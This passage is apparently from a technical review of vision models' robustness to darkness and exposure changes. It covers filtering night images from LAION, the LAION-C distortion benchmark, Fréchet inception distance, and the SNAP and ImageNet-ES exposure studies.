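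Leftover renditions can only have helped the LAION-Natural model on the rendition tests, so without them the gap of 22 points would be at least as large. They do weaken the claim that CLIP generalises a little to renditions it has never seen, because some of the 17.8% may be due to them.

One check suggests that a small remainder of renditions has little effect. About 1.2% of ImageNet's training images, or some 15,000, are renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered them out and trained ordinary classifiers on the rest, accuracy did not change significantly. But the mixing experiments suggest that a few renditions have more effect when added to tens of millions of photographs, so a small remainder could still matter in LAION-Natural.

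### A definition of night for web images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues believe their method would work for other kinds of image if someone can label a small set of examples. For night, the difficult examples are pictures taken at dusk or in lit rooms.

*GT-Loc* (2025) describes a model that estimates when and where a photograph was taken. Its training set excludes photographs taken before sunrise or after sunset, with those times calculated from each photograph's date and location. It also excludes indoor pictures, which a scene-recognition program helped to identify. This method counts dusk as night and avoids having to decide how to classify lit rooms, but it needs a date, a time and a location, which most LAION images lack.

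A brightness rule can find dark images from their pixels alone. *Day2Dark* (2022), a study of how well programs recognise activities in dark videos, counts a video as dark if its average brightness is 40 or less, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. By this measure, between 1.9% and 8.3% of the videos in six common datasets are dark. On web images, the rule would miss a floodlit stadium at night and wrongly include a watch photographed on black velvet.

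Other researchers have people judge each picture. *Time-of-Day Neural Style Transfer for Architectural Photographs* (2022) divides more than 20,000 pictures of buildings into day, night, "golden" for the yellowish light around sunrise and sunset, and "blue" for the blue hour. These categories handle dusk well, but they were designed for building exteriors. *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (2025) uses four labels: daylight, sunset or sunrise, night, and indoor. A kitchen therefore gets the same label at noon and at midnight.

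For *The Cube++ Illumination Estimation Dataset* (2020), annotators recorded the time of day, the type of light (natural or artificial) and the place (indoors or outdoors) separately, and could answer "unknown" for each. They would label a windowless office as indoors and artificially lit, with the time unknown. A filter to remove night images could keep only images that clearly show daylight and discard the unknown ones, much as LAION-Natural leaves out ambiguous images.

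The result could depend on whether the filter removes images of dusk and dimly lit rooms. These images might help a model handle night scenes, just as other drawn styles helped Kempf and colleagues' models with sketches. Training models on two filtered datasets, one without night scenes and one without any dark pictures, would help show how much these images contribute.

### A classifier for something rare

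About a quarter of the 19,000 images labelled for LAION-Natural were renditions. Night scenes made up only 28 in 10,000 of the consumer photographs of 2007. At that rate, 19,000 images would include about 53, too few to train and test a classifier. Researchers would have to search for more by caption, brightness or similarity to known night pictures. Each method would find some kinds of night scene more often than others, and a classifier trained on skylines may miss a dark stairwell.

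A low share of missed night images would also be a better target than a precision of 98%. If 28 in 10,000 images show night, a classifier that labelled every image "day" would be 99.7% precise and would remove nothing. At that assumed rate, LAION-200M has 560,000 night images, and a classifier that missed 5% of them would leave 28,000 in the dataset.

The classifier would have to catch all of about 300 previously unseen night images to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. Even then, up to 5,600 night images could remain. The calculation holds only if the 300 are typical of night images in LAION.

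### Retraining and testing

The next step would be to train one model on the filtered data and another on an equally large control set that still includes night images. The 28 CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, just under 300 each on average. Models trained on 57 million images probably took longer than that, but a well-equipped university group could train two such models.

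The effect might be harder to detect than for renditions. A random sample of 57 million images contains at least 4.5 million renditions, but at the assumed rate it has only about 160,000 night images, or one in 360. Accuracy also varies somewhat between training runs on the same data, so the researchers would need several runs of each model. A third dataset with extra night images would help show how much they can improve accuracy. Putting all 560,000 night images from LAION-200M into a set of 57 million would raise their share to about 1%.

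Night images that the filter missed would matter most if the two models did about equally well, because that could mean either that models can do without night images or that the few thousand left in the training set were enough. A large gap would be convincing even if some night images remained, as it was for renditions.

The night test set would need cleaning as well, since a model trained only on daylight could correctly classify some of ExDark's twilight and daytime scenes. Most of ExDark's pictures came from the web, so LAION may also contain copies of them. The night filter would remove these copies from one training set but not from the control, giving the control model an advantage from having seen test images rather than night images in general. Removing the copies from both training sets would solve this.

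A paired test set would be better still. One such set, Tokyo 24/7, has smartphone photos of 375 scenes by day, at sunset and at night. *Dark Side Augmentation* uses it to test whether programs can find pictures of the same place, so the set would need new labels to test object recognition.

### Smaller experiments that come close

A search of research preprints found no web-scale version of this experiment, though one may exist. Kempf and colleagues proposed extending the LAION filter to individual drawn styles but lacked the computing power.

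The closest match is a pair of small models in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* that classify camera-trap images. One trained on about 3,200 daytime images, and the other on the same images plus 3,700 nighttime images. The researchers left out the hours around dawn and dusk, which separated day from night cleanly except for some errors in the recorded times.

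This comparison differs from the experiment above in three ways. Both models had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains some low-light images. The second model also had more than twice as many training images as the first, so any advantage could come partly from the extra data. Finally, only 4% of the night images showed no animal, compared with 16% of the daytime ones, so the second model could learn to associate darkness with the presence of an animal.

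Loh and Chan did keep the number of training images fixed when they fine-tuned models on mixtures of bright images from COCO and low-light images from ExDark. The mixtures ranged from all bright to all low-light, and they tested every model on the same images. Balanced mixtures did not raise overall performance, unlike the mixtures of photographs and renditions. Loh and Chan also found that one of their networks represented bright and low-light images as two distinct groups, and concluded that the two may need separate models. But all the bright images came from one collection and all the low-light images from another, so the separation may reflect differences between the collections as much as differences in light.

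## Inventing distortions the web does not contain: LAION-C

To keep night out of a web-scale dataset, researchers would need a reliable classifier and would have to train at least two large models. It is easier to leave the training data alone and test models on photographs altered in ways so odd that the web is unlikely to contain anything like them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this with six invented distortions, one of which changes the light in the picture. It was meant to replace ImageNet-C, an older test whose distortions were new to most models when it came out but no longer are.

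### How blur and noise became familiar

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which was made by using programs to apply 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The damage includes noise, blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Some kinds are related to darkness. Gaussian noise, a random speckle, can appear in low light, and the brightness corruption imitates changes in daylight.

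Because some kinds of damage hide more than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each model with AlexNet, an early image network:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five strengths) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The newer network ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on the original photographs, but on average only 23% fewer on the damaged ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich let researchers train on any extra data but discouraged training on the 15 corruptions themselves. That rule kept the corruptions fairly new to models while most training sets were small and clean. But Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that are common in real pictures, so a dataset collected from the web contains many examples of them. A model trained on LAION-400M can learn from noisy and blurry pictures without anyone breaking the rule.

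Even so, ImageNet-C is still in use. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) lists it among the standard tests for methods that adjust a model while it is running. It also remains hard for some models. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model averaged 25.7% on it, with 55.0% on the brightness corruption and 13.0% on Gaussian noise. CLIP has almost certainly seen noisy photographs in training, so a low score on a kind of damage does not show that the damage was missing from the training data. Some images are hard because the damage hides the object, which happens often enough at ImageNet-C's strongest level that *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out.

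### Six distortions

Li and colleagues first tested current models on a larger pool of distortions. The models did well on the simpler ones, so the final six are hard for models and vary in difficulty for people. The table gives the settings for the weakest and strongest of the five levels.

| Distortion | What it does | Weakest level | Strongest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with part of another photograph that has a similar average colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
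| Glitched | Moves random regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured lines | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid | Change of 50 | Change of 150 to 255 |

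Li and colleagues describe the Mosaic settings both as tile sizes and as the number of tiles along each side. Only tile size fits their results, because accuracy falls as the setting rises, and larger tiles hide more of the picture.

LAION-C applies six distortions, each at five strengths, to 4,368 of ImageNet's validation photographs, making 131,040 images. The photographs are sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, chair and fruit, because people took the same test and ImageNet's own 1,000 classes would have been too many for them. Random guessing gets 6.25% right. Each class has 273 photographs, a number chosen so that a difference of 3% between two models would be statistically significant. The set excludes photographs that show objects from more than one class.

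Every distorted image in LAION-C has an undistorted original, so the test set is perfectly paired, unlike Dark Zurich. Although the distortions are new, the original photographs are old and public, so a model may well have learned from some of them.

### A checkerboard of light and dark

The Luminance Checkerboard distortion divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14-by-14 grid and makes alternate cells brighter or darker. Li and colleagues included it to test whether a model can adapt to light that varies across a picture, as human vision does.

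Suppose a cup has a brightness of 120 and the table behind it 100. At the weakest level, these values become 170 and 150 in a brightened cell and 70 and 50 in a darkened one, so the difference stays at 20. At the strongest level, a change of 150 would take both values below zero in a darkened cell. If the program cuts values off at 0 and 255, the cup and table both become black. In a brightened cell they become 255 and 250, so a faint edge remains.

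Real dimming multiplies brightness by a fraction instead of subtracting from it. With a tenth of the light, and a camera that does not compensate, the cup and table would have values of about 12 and 10, a difference that noise could easily hide. The checkerboard also adds no noise and brightens half the picture, so it looks more like sunlight through a blind than a street at night.

### Searching by name

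Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C differs more than ImageNet-C from the data used to train web-trained models. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and for related concepts, and easily found pictures with similar damage. One clear example of a corruption is enough to show that LAION contains it.

Li and colleagues report no such search for their own six distortions, some of which resemble images already on the web. They took the idea for their Glitched distortion from free software for making glitch art, and they cite earlier research that used similar glitches and a similar overlay of shapes. Their versions are more extreme, but a search for "glitch" in LAION's captions would probably find some matches.

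A search would be less useful for Luminance Checkerboard, which has no everyday name. If it found nothing, such pictures might not exist, or people might caption them in other words.

The lay summary of *LAION-C* says that today's models "haven't already seen" its pictures. Li and colleagues' design criterion was weaker, requiring only that each distortion have a low probability of occurring even in a web-scale dataset. A distortion could meet that criterion and still occur hundreds of times in LAION-400M. This weaker claim is plausible for all six distortions, but it would need support from a search or sample of the data.

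### Difficulty as a sign of novelty

For their second argument, Li and colleagues compared the same models' scores on LAION-C and on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. The scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. The researchers reason that models with almost perfect scores on a test either generalise very well or have already been trained on similar images. If the same models score much lower on another test, its images are probably less like their training data.

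But Li and colleagues made LAION-C hard on purpose, setting the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision model, did no better than guessing. This difficulty doesn't show that the distortions are missing from the web. Blur is one of the most common faults in images on the web, and enough of it would also make photographs impossible to recognise.

Some of the distortions also add misleading evidence. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, a mosaic of a fruit, it answered "butterfly" and explained that many of the small pictures showed butterflies. It had recognised the tiles correctly, but they conflicted with the overall image. That conflict would make the picture hard even for a model trained on many mosaics.

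Models trained only on ImageNet could help show whether accuracy falls on LAION-C because the distortions are new to the models or because the images are harder. ImageNet-C's corruptions are nearly as unfamiliar to these models as LAION-C's, so if they also lose far more accuracy on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, the extra loss must come mostly from the images being harder. Li and colleagues tested six smaller networks of this kind, which scored between 19% and 33% on LAION-C, but did not use them as a control.

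The scores also don't simply rise with the size of the training data. A ViT-B model first trained on LAION-2B scored 36.4%, while another ViT-B, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%. The two best models, at 67.5% and 66.8%, had learned from about 30 and 38 million images rather than billions. The models also differ in design, so these results don't show that web data are useless, but they do mean that a low score on LAION-C is a poor guide to what a model's training set contained.

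### Measuring the distance between sets of images

The third argument uses the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), a measure of how much two sets of images differ. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to compare computer-generated images with real ones. A network first turns every image into a list of numbers, its features. The next step is to calculate each set's average features, μ, and a table of how the features vary together, Σ. The distance between sets 1 and 2 is

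FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

where Tr means the sum of the numbers on the table's diagonal. If there were only one feature, with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, this would reduce to

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Li and colleagues found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. So LAION-C's images differ more from LAION's than ImageNet-C's do, at least in the features the researchers used.

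The Fréchet distance is a single number, so it does not show how two sets of images differ. If brightness is the only feature, two sets with equal standard deviations and averages 10 apart have a distance of 100. So do two sets with the same average and standard deviations of 5 and 15. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the distance into parts. They compared the photographs in COCO with images that a program generated to match COCO's captions. A single direction accounted for 24% of the total distance, and it mostly reflected whether a picture showed one simple subject or a cluttered scene.

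The content of the pictures could affect LAION-C's distance in the same way. Its photographs belong to 16 classes and each clearly shows one kind of object, while LAION contains almost everything people put on the web. Li and colleagues do not report the distance between LAION and the undistorted photographs, so it is unclear how much of the distance of 70 comes from the distortions.

The distance also depends on how strongly the images are distorted. Heusel and colleagues showed that it rises steadily as noise, blur or black rectangles become more severe. A set of very blurry pictures could therefore be further from LAION than a set of slightly blurry ones, although LAION contains both. But Lee and Kim cite a later finding that stronger distortion can lower the distance, so it does not measure severity reliably either.

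The distance also depends on which network supplies the features. The usual one is Inception-V3, which learned to classify ImageNet photographs, as *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) explains. Li and colleagues used a CLIP model instead. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) suggests that CLIP's features may suit varied images better, because CLIP learned from many kinds of picture. That makes it a sensible choice for LAION, but its features capture only the differences it learned to represent. If they hardly change when a checkerboard covers a picture, the distance will be small no matter how rare such pictures are.

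The main problem is that FID compares whole sets of images, so even with perfect features it could not detect a small number of matching images. Suppose that one in a thousand images in LAION-400M, or 400,000, were glitch art. Deleting them would move LAION's average features by only a thousandth of the gap between glitch art and the other images. The distance to LAION-C would hardly change, even though all the domain contamination was gone. Similarly, a set of night photographs could be far from LAION even if LAION contained a million of them. The figures of 70 and 40 are therefore evidence that LAION-C is less typical of the web than ImageNet-C, but not that LAION-C's distortions are absent from the web.

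### Fine-tuning on the distortions

A distortion might also be so strong that nobody could recognise what it covers. Li and colleagues checked this by *fine-tuning* a model (training it further on examples of the task). They used ViT-H, a large vision model trained first on LAION-2B and then on ImageNet. They applied the six distortions to more than 336,000 ImageNet training images and trained the model on those, keeping the test images separate. The table gives the model's accuracy on LAION-C in percent.

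| Distortion | All levels, before | All levels, after | Strongest level, before | Strongest level, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 47.1 | 93.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 56.6 | 92.5 |

On undistorted pictures of the same classes, the model scored 99.8% before fine-tuning and 99.2% after. The checkerboard had therefore lowered its score by 11.6 points, and fine-tuning recovered 9.6 of them. Mosaic had lowered it by 54.6 points, and fine-tuning recovered 35.4. Most of the loss on these four distortions came from what the model had not learned rather than from information missing from the pictures.

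The results for Geometric Shapes and Stickers are less clear because two of the paper's tables conflict. One lists the model's accuracy on Geometric Shapes before fine-tuning as 64.4%, but the figures for the five levels in the other average 12%. On Stickers, the model scored only 14.3% at the strongest level even after fine-tuning, so those pictures may contain too little information to recognise the object.

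It is safer to read the accuracy after fine-tuning as showing that at least this much is possible. Li and colleagues treat it as an upper bound that no ordinary model should be expected to reach, but another model, a ViT-L first trained on OpenAI's own web data, scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard without any training on the distortions, slightly more than the fine-tuned model.

The remaining information need not come from the object either. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model relies on cues people would not use. For example, if most fish in the training images swim in blue water, a model could learn to call a blue mosaic a fish. Extra training usually helps with rare things too, as it did with the rare birds in Let It Wag!, so the gain is not evidence that the distortions were absent from the earlier training.

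The same check would be useful for night photographs. If fine-tuning on other night pictures brought a model close to its daytime accuracy, the test images could not be too dark to classify. But the check would need a large set of labelled night images, whereas Li and colleagues could distort as many training images as they needed.

### People and models on the same pictures

To find out how hard the distortions are for people, Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened room. Each saw 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Students could earn a cash bonus for high accuracy. Each student saw two of the distortions, so only about six students saw each one. The table compares the students' accuracy, in percent, with the highest score among the 18 models that Li and colleagues list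 individually.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |

The best models and the best people were close on the first three distortions, but the best model was far ahead on the checkerboard. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also beat the best person there, with 80.1% and 84.4%. People might have done better with more time. Still, the result suggests that when night test sets use human judgement to decide which parts of a picture are unreadable, they may include parts that a model can read.

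People and models also got different pictures wrong. Li and colleagues measured this with *error consistency*:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, p_e is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If they are both right or both wrong on 65% of pictures, κ is about 0.27. The values in the study ranged from roughly 0 to 0.45, where 1 would mean that both failed on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues think some models use the background to guess the object, especially when shapes or stickers cover most of it.

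### New to the model, yet easy

ViT-L handled Luminance Checkerboard almost perfectly, so there is hardly any failure for missing training data to explain. If this distortion is missing from the web, as Li and colleagues intended, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple link between novelty and failure. If the web does contain it, their design failed for the one distortion that concerns light.

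The same ViT-L scored only 52.6% on Mosaic, which Li and colleagues also chose for its rarity. Accuracy seems to depend on how a distortion changes the evidence in the picture. The checkerboard leaves most edges and textures in place except at its strongest level, while a mosaic replaces them with those of other objects.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models' design may also help. Vision transformers such as ViT-L divide a picture into small square patches, which might let them process light and dark regions separately. But three of the vision transformers have patches 16 pixels wide, which match the checkerboard's cells exactly, and they scored only about 70%. ViT-L's patches are 14 pixels wide and mostly straddle the cells' edges, so an exact match between patches and cells cannot be the explanation.

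The model may have learned what it needed from ordinary pictures. A web-scale dataset contains many objects half in shadow, and a model that can recognise a dog in the shade of a tree may need little more to recognise one under a checkerboard pattern. If so, a model could also do well on some kinds of night picture without having trained on any, by using what it learned from pictures of shade and dusk. A good score at night would then not prove that the training data included night pictures.

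### A stand-in for the unexpected

Li and colleagues accept that their distortions are highly artificial. They argue that a test has to be artificial to be new to web-trained models, which have probably seen every realistic kind of damage. No camera will produce a Luminance Checkerboard, but a model in use will eventually receive some input that nobody planned for. On this view, a model that can handle six unrelated distortions it was not trained on is more likely to handle a seventh.

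The argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence that scores on LAION-C predict performance in real conditions that models haven't seen. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 40 models on LAION-C and ImageNet-C and found a Kendall's τ of 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, the two tests put a pair of models in the same order about 83% of the time. Robustness to invented distortions is therefore somewhat correlated with robustness to familiar ones, perhaps because better models do better on most tests. Nobody seems to have compared LAION-C rankings with rankings on night photographs.

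For someone choosing a security camera, it makes more sense to test the conditions the camera will face. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this by having GPT-4o pick suitable kinds of image damage from a fixed list, based on a description of the field of use. Such a test is more relevant to a particular job, but the model being tested was probably trained on most of the conditions. A realistic simulation of darkness has the same advantage and weakness, and it keeps the exact pairing of LAION-C.

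A search of research preprints found no later paper with scores on LAION-C, though some may exist. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from 2024 versions and are weak evidence about the models of 2026. A newer test, *DistortBench* (2026), measures how well 18 vision-language models identify the distortion in a picture instead of the object. On distortions of luminance, their accuracy ranged from 19.4% to 59.2%, where guessing would give 25%. A model that recognises a dog in strange light may still be unable to identify the distortion, because the two tasks require different skills.

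LAION-C's distortions may also become less novel over time. Li and colleagues have put the images and the code online, and ask others not to train on them except for analysis. Future web-scale datasets could still include copies of the test images, or other images made with the same code. Anyone who uses LAION-C to test a model trained after 2025 would have to check its training data for both.

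## Photographing the same objects at every exposure: SNAP

A program applies LAION-C's distortions to finished photographs, whereas dim light affects a picture while the camera is taking it. After their audit of 13 datasets, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed ordinary objects at exposures ranging from almost black to almost white. They called the test set SNAP, for shutter speed, ISO sensitivity and aperture, and tested 52 vision models and 43 people on it.

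### A hundred scenes in a dark room

The researchers put a Canon camera on a tripod in a blacked-out room, facing a table with a grey cloth. Two LED panels beside the table gave the only light. They photographed 100 scenes, ten for each of ten object classes: backpack, tie, water bottle, cup, laptop, mouse, remote control, keyboard, mobile phone and comic book. All ten classes are also in ImageNet and COCO. Each scene had two to five objects of one class, such as five different water bottles.

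The researchers photographed each scene at 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day, and at 10 lux, roughly twilight. At each level they first used the camera's automatic settings. A program then stepped the camera through every combination of 18 shutter times (1/4000 of a second to 30 seconds), seven sensitivities (ISO 100 to 6400) and five apertures (f/5.6 to f/22). Neighbouring values differ by one *stop*, which doubles or halves the brightness of the picture.

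That makes 630 combinations per scene and light level, or 126,000 pictures in all. The researchers discarded pictures in which more than 95% of the pixels were pure black or pure white, and kept 37,558. SNAP is therefore a paired test set with hundreds of versions of each scene, and nothing moves between versions.

### Exposure equivalence and EV offset

A photographer who halves the shutter time and doubles the sensitivity gets a picture of the same brightness. *Exposure equivalence* is the name for this relation between different settings that give the same exposure. To group such pictures, Kotseruba and Tsotsos gave each one an *EV offset*:

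EV offset = EV of the best exposure − EV of the settings used

SNAP defines the best exposure as the value closest to the camera's automatic choice, which was EV 11 at 1,000 lux and EV 5 at 10 lux. An offset of −1 means the picture received half as much light as at the best exposure, and +1 means it received twice as much as at the best exposure.

| Light | Aperture | Shutter time | ISO | EV | EV offset |
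| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 lux | f/5.6 | 1/60 s | 100 | 11 | 0 |
| 1,000 lux | f/11 | 1/60 s | 400 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 lux | f/5.6 | 1 s | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,000 lux | f/5.6 | 1/500 s | 100 | 14 | −3 |
| 10 lux | f/5.6 | 8 s | 100 | 2 | +3 |

The first three rows would give nearly the same picture, although the scene in the third had a hundredth of the light. The fourth picture would be dark and the fifth washed out.

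Camera settings that give the same exposure don't produce identical pictures, because a higher sensitivity adds noise and a narrower aperture brings more of the scene into focus. Exposures also don't match exactly across the two light levels. The light differs by a factor of 100, but the six stops between EV 11 and EV 5 make up for a factor of only 64, so a 10-lux picture should get about a third less light than a 1,000-lux picture with the same offset.

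### Classifiers and detectors

The 23 classifiers, which name the object in a picture, did best at EV offsets from −2 to 2. In that range, eight of the top ten matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy. All of them did worse on darker and brighter pictures, especially the darker ones. Only two classifiers, both CLIP models, had an average accuracy across all exposures that was close to their ImageNet accuracy. The others fell short by 10 to 50%.

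Some of that shortfall has nothing to do with exposure. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the phones, usually because they misclassified modern phones as iPods. The change in accuracy across exposures within SNAP is better evidence of the effect of light, because the objects stay the same.

Models with more training data lost less accuracy. Every classifier that averaged more than 80% had at least 200 million parameters and 400 million training images. CLIP ConvNeXt-XXL, trained on LAION-2B, still got more than 70% right at an offset of −5, where the picture is almost black, and at +8, where it is almost white. Kotseruba and Tsotsos connect this with the wider range of exposures they found in LAION-400M. They may be right, but the models with the most data were also among the largest, and they did not run a test that changed only the exposures in a training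 set.

Exposure affected the 16 object detectors more strongly, and their results got worse even within the well-exposed range. They still placed their boxes fairly accurately but left more objects unidentified. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect that the cause is the networks inside the detectors, most of which were first trained on ImageNet. OWL-ViT, a detector built on a CLIP network, made more errors overall, but its results varied less with exposure, which fits that explanation.

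The detectors did worse on over-exposed pictures than on under-exposed ones, while the classifiers did the opposite. This hints that the models themselves contribute to the drop in accuracy, because if bad exposure only removed detail from the pictures, both kinds of model should do worst on the same ones. It is only a hint, since finding an object and naming it may depend on different details.

### Different answers to nearly the same picture

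Kotseruba and Tsotsos also checked whether a model gives the same answer to equivalent exposures of one scene. For each scene and EV offset, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the model's scores, and counted the group as inconsistent if

σ / μ > 1

The share of inconsistent groups, called *parameter sensitivity*, was over 20% for some classifiers and nearly 10% even for the five best. The problem also affected well-exposed pictures.

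These figures probably understate the inconsistency. A classifier's answer is either right (1) or wrong (0). If it is right on a share p of the pictures in a group, then μ = p and σ = √(p(1 − p)), so σ/μ exceeds 1 only when p is below one half. A classifier that recognises a cup in only six of ten nearly identical pictures therefore counts as consistent.

Noise and focus could account for some of the changed answers, and so could information about the camera that people don't notice. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, blanked out 95% of each photograph and tried to identify the camera's manufacturer from 47 image networks' representations of the rest. With CLIP-type networks they succeeded more than 20% of the time, and in some cases more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. They also identified exposure, aperture and sensitivity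 better than chance. Traces of how a picture was made can also change which object a classifier names, although Ramos and colleagues showed this with file compression and similar processing rather than with exposure.

A vision-language model's answers also vary with how it is asked. Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate streets from photographs taken on different dates. Even when nothing on the street had changed, the ratings shifted by two-thirds of the average difference between two streets in the same city. About half of that shift came from the scoring, including the order of the questions, rather than the photographs.

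SNAP shuffles the options in its multiple-choice questions for each picture, which may cause some of the inconsistency but can't explain all of it. DeepSeek-VL-7B was very consistent when it chose the object class from shuffled options, but had a parameter sensitivity of 10–20% on the other questions, two of which had no options to shuffle.

### People and vision-language models

Kotseruba and Tsotsos asked 13 vision-language models what kind of object each picture showed and how many there were. Each question had an open and a multiple-choice version. The 43 people each answered two of these four versions, for 200 pictures in total, which they viewed on a calibrated screen in a dark room. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and a mask immediately replaced it. The short viewing time was meant to limit people to a single pass through the visual system, because most of the models also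 process an image in one pass.

| | All exposures | Well-exposed pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 74% | 78% |
| VILA1.5-7B | 68% | 77% |

People did best at an EV offset of +1. Below −3, the pictures looked mostly black to them, and their accuracy fell to chance. Many wrote that they could not answer. People remained accurate on over-exposed pictures and beat nearly all the models there. Qwen2-VL-7B had a higher average than people only because its accuracy fell so little on dark pictures.

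People's 9-point lead on well-exposed pictures may partly reflect the scoring, which treats a model's answer as wrong if it ignores the requested format, for instance by giving a long explanation instead of a number. When the task was to choose the object's class from a list, four models beat people's best result of 98.3%. All the models were small, open ones from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

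### What a nearly black picture still contains

Suppose a cup in a very dark picture has a brightness of 6, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the cloth behind it has a brightness of 3. Both look black on a screen, but a model receives the numbers, and multiplying them by 20 gives 120 and 60, which are easy to tell apart. The multiplication also enlarges the noise, and it can't restore differences that the camera rounded to zero.

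ConvNeXt-XXL's accuracy of over 70% shows that most of SNAP's nearly black pictures still contain enough information to identify the object. Lost information therefore can't fully explain most of the errors another classifier makes on the same pictures. That classifier lacks something ConvNeXt-XXL has, which could be training on dark pictures, more varied training in general or greater size. ConvNeXt-XXL's own errors are harder to interpret, because some of those pictures may be unreadable and others may only be too hard for this model.

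Some models could read SNAP's darkest pictures even though people could not. As with LAION-C's checkerboard, people's failure is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people, who don't learn from a finite training set. They propose ranking distortions by how far human accuracy drops, and suggest that images on which people do no better than chance contain little or no recognisable information. That may be true of many of the distortions they studied, such as heavy blurring, but it is not true of SNAP's darkest pictures.

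The viewing conditions probably made the difference larger. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people who saw each image for only 40 milliseconds still recognised 90.2% of upright objects but made many errors on objects in odd positions. Such brief viewing may cause similar errors when the light is unusual. SNAP's viewers also couldn't brighten the picture or let their eyes adjust to it.

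In principle, a vision system can classify pictures using very little light. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (Ma, Laydevant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorted small, simple pictures of clothing with 73% accuracy from an average of 4.9 detected photons per picture, and with 82% accuracy from 17 photons. Ma and colleagues trained the optics and the network together for this task, so an ordinary camera would need far more light.

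### Photographing ImageNet from a screen

Arranging real objects limited SNAP to 100 scenes. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) covered far more scenes by displaying 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographing the screen. They collected 202,000 photographs for their dataset, ImageNet-ES (for environment and sensor), varying shutter time, aperture and sensitivity, with the ceiling lamps on and off.

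The table gives accuracy in percent on the test part, which has 1,000 of the pictures and 27 manual settings. The middle three models are almost the same size.

| Model | Parameters | Main training data | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | ImageNet | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
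| SwinV2-B | 88 million | ImageNet | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-b | 87 million | LAION-2B | 94.3 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 92.7 |
| DINOv2-b | 90 million | 142 million selected images | 93.6 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 92.2 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | LAION-2B | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |

As with SNAP, models trained on more than ImageNet lost less performance. Comparing the three models of equal size suggests that size isn't the only reason, although they also differ in design and training method. The amount of data isn't the only reason either, since DINOv2-b was trained on far fewer images than OpenCLIP-b and lost less.

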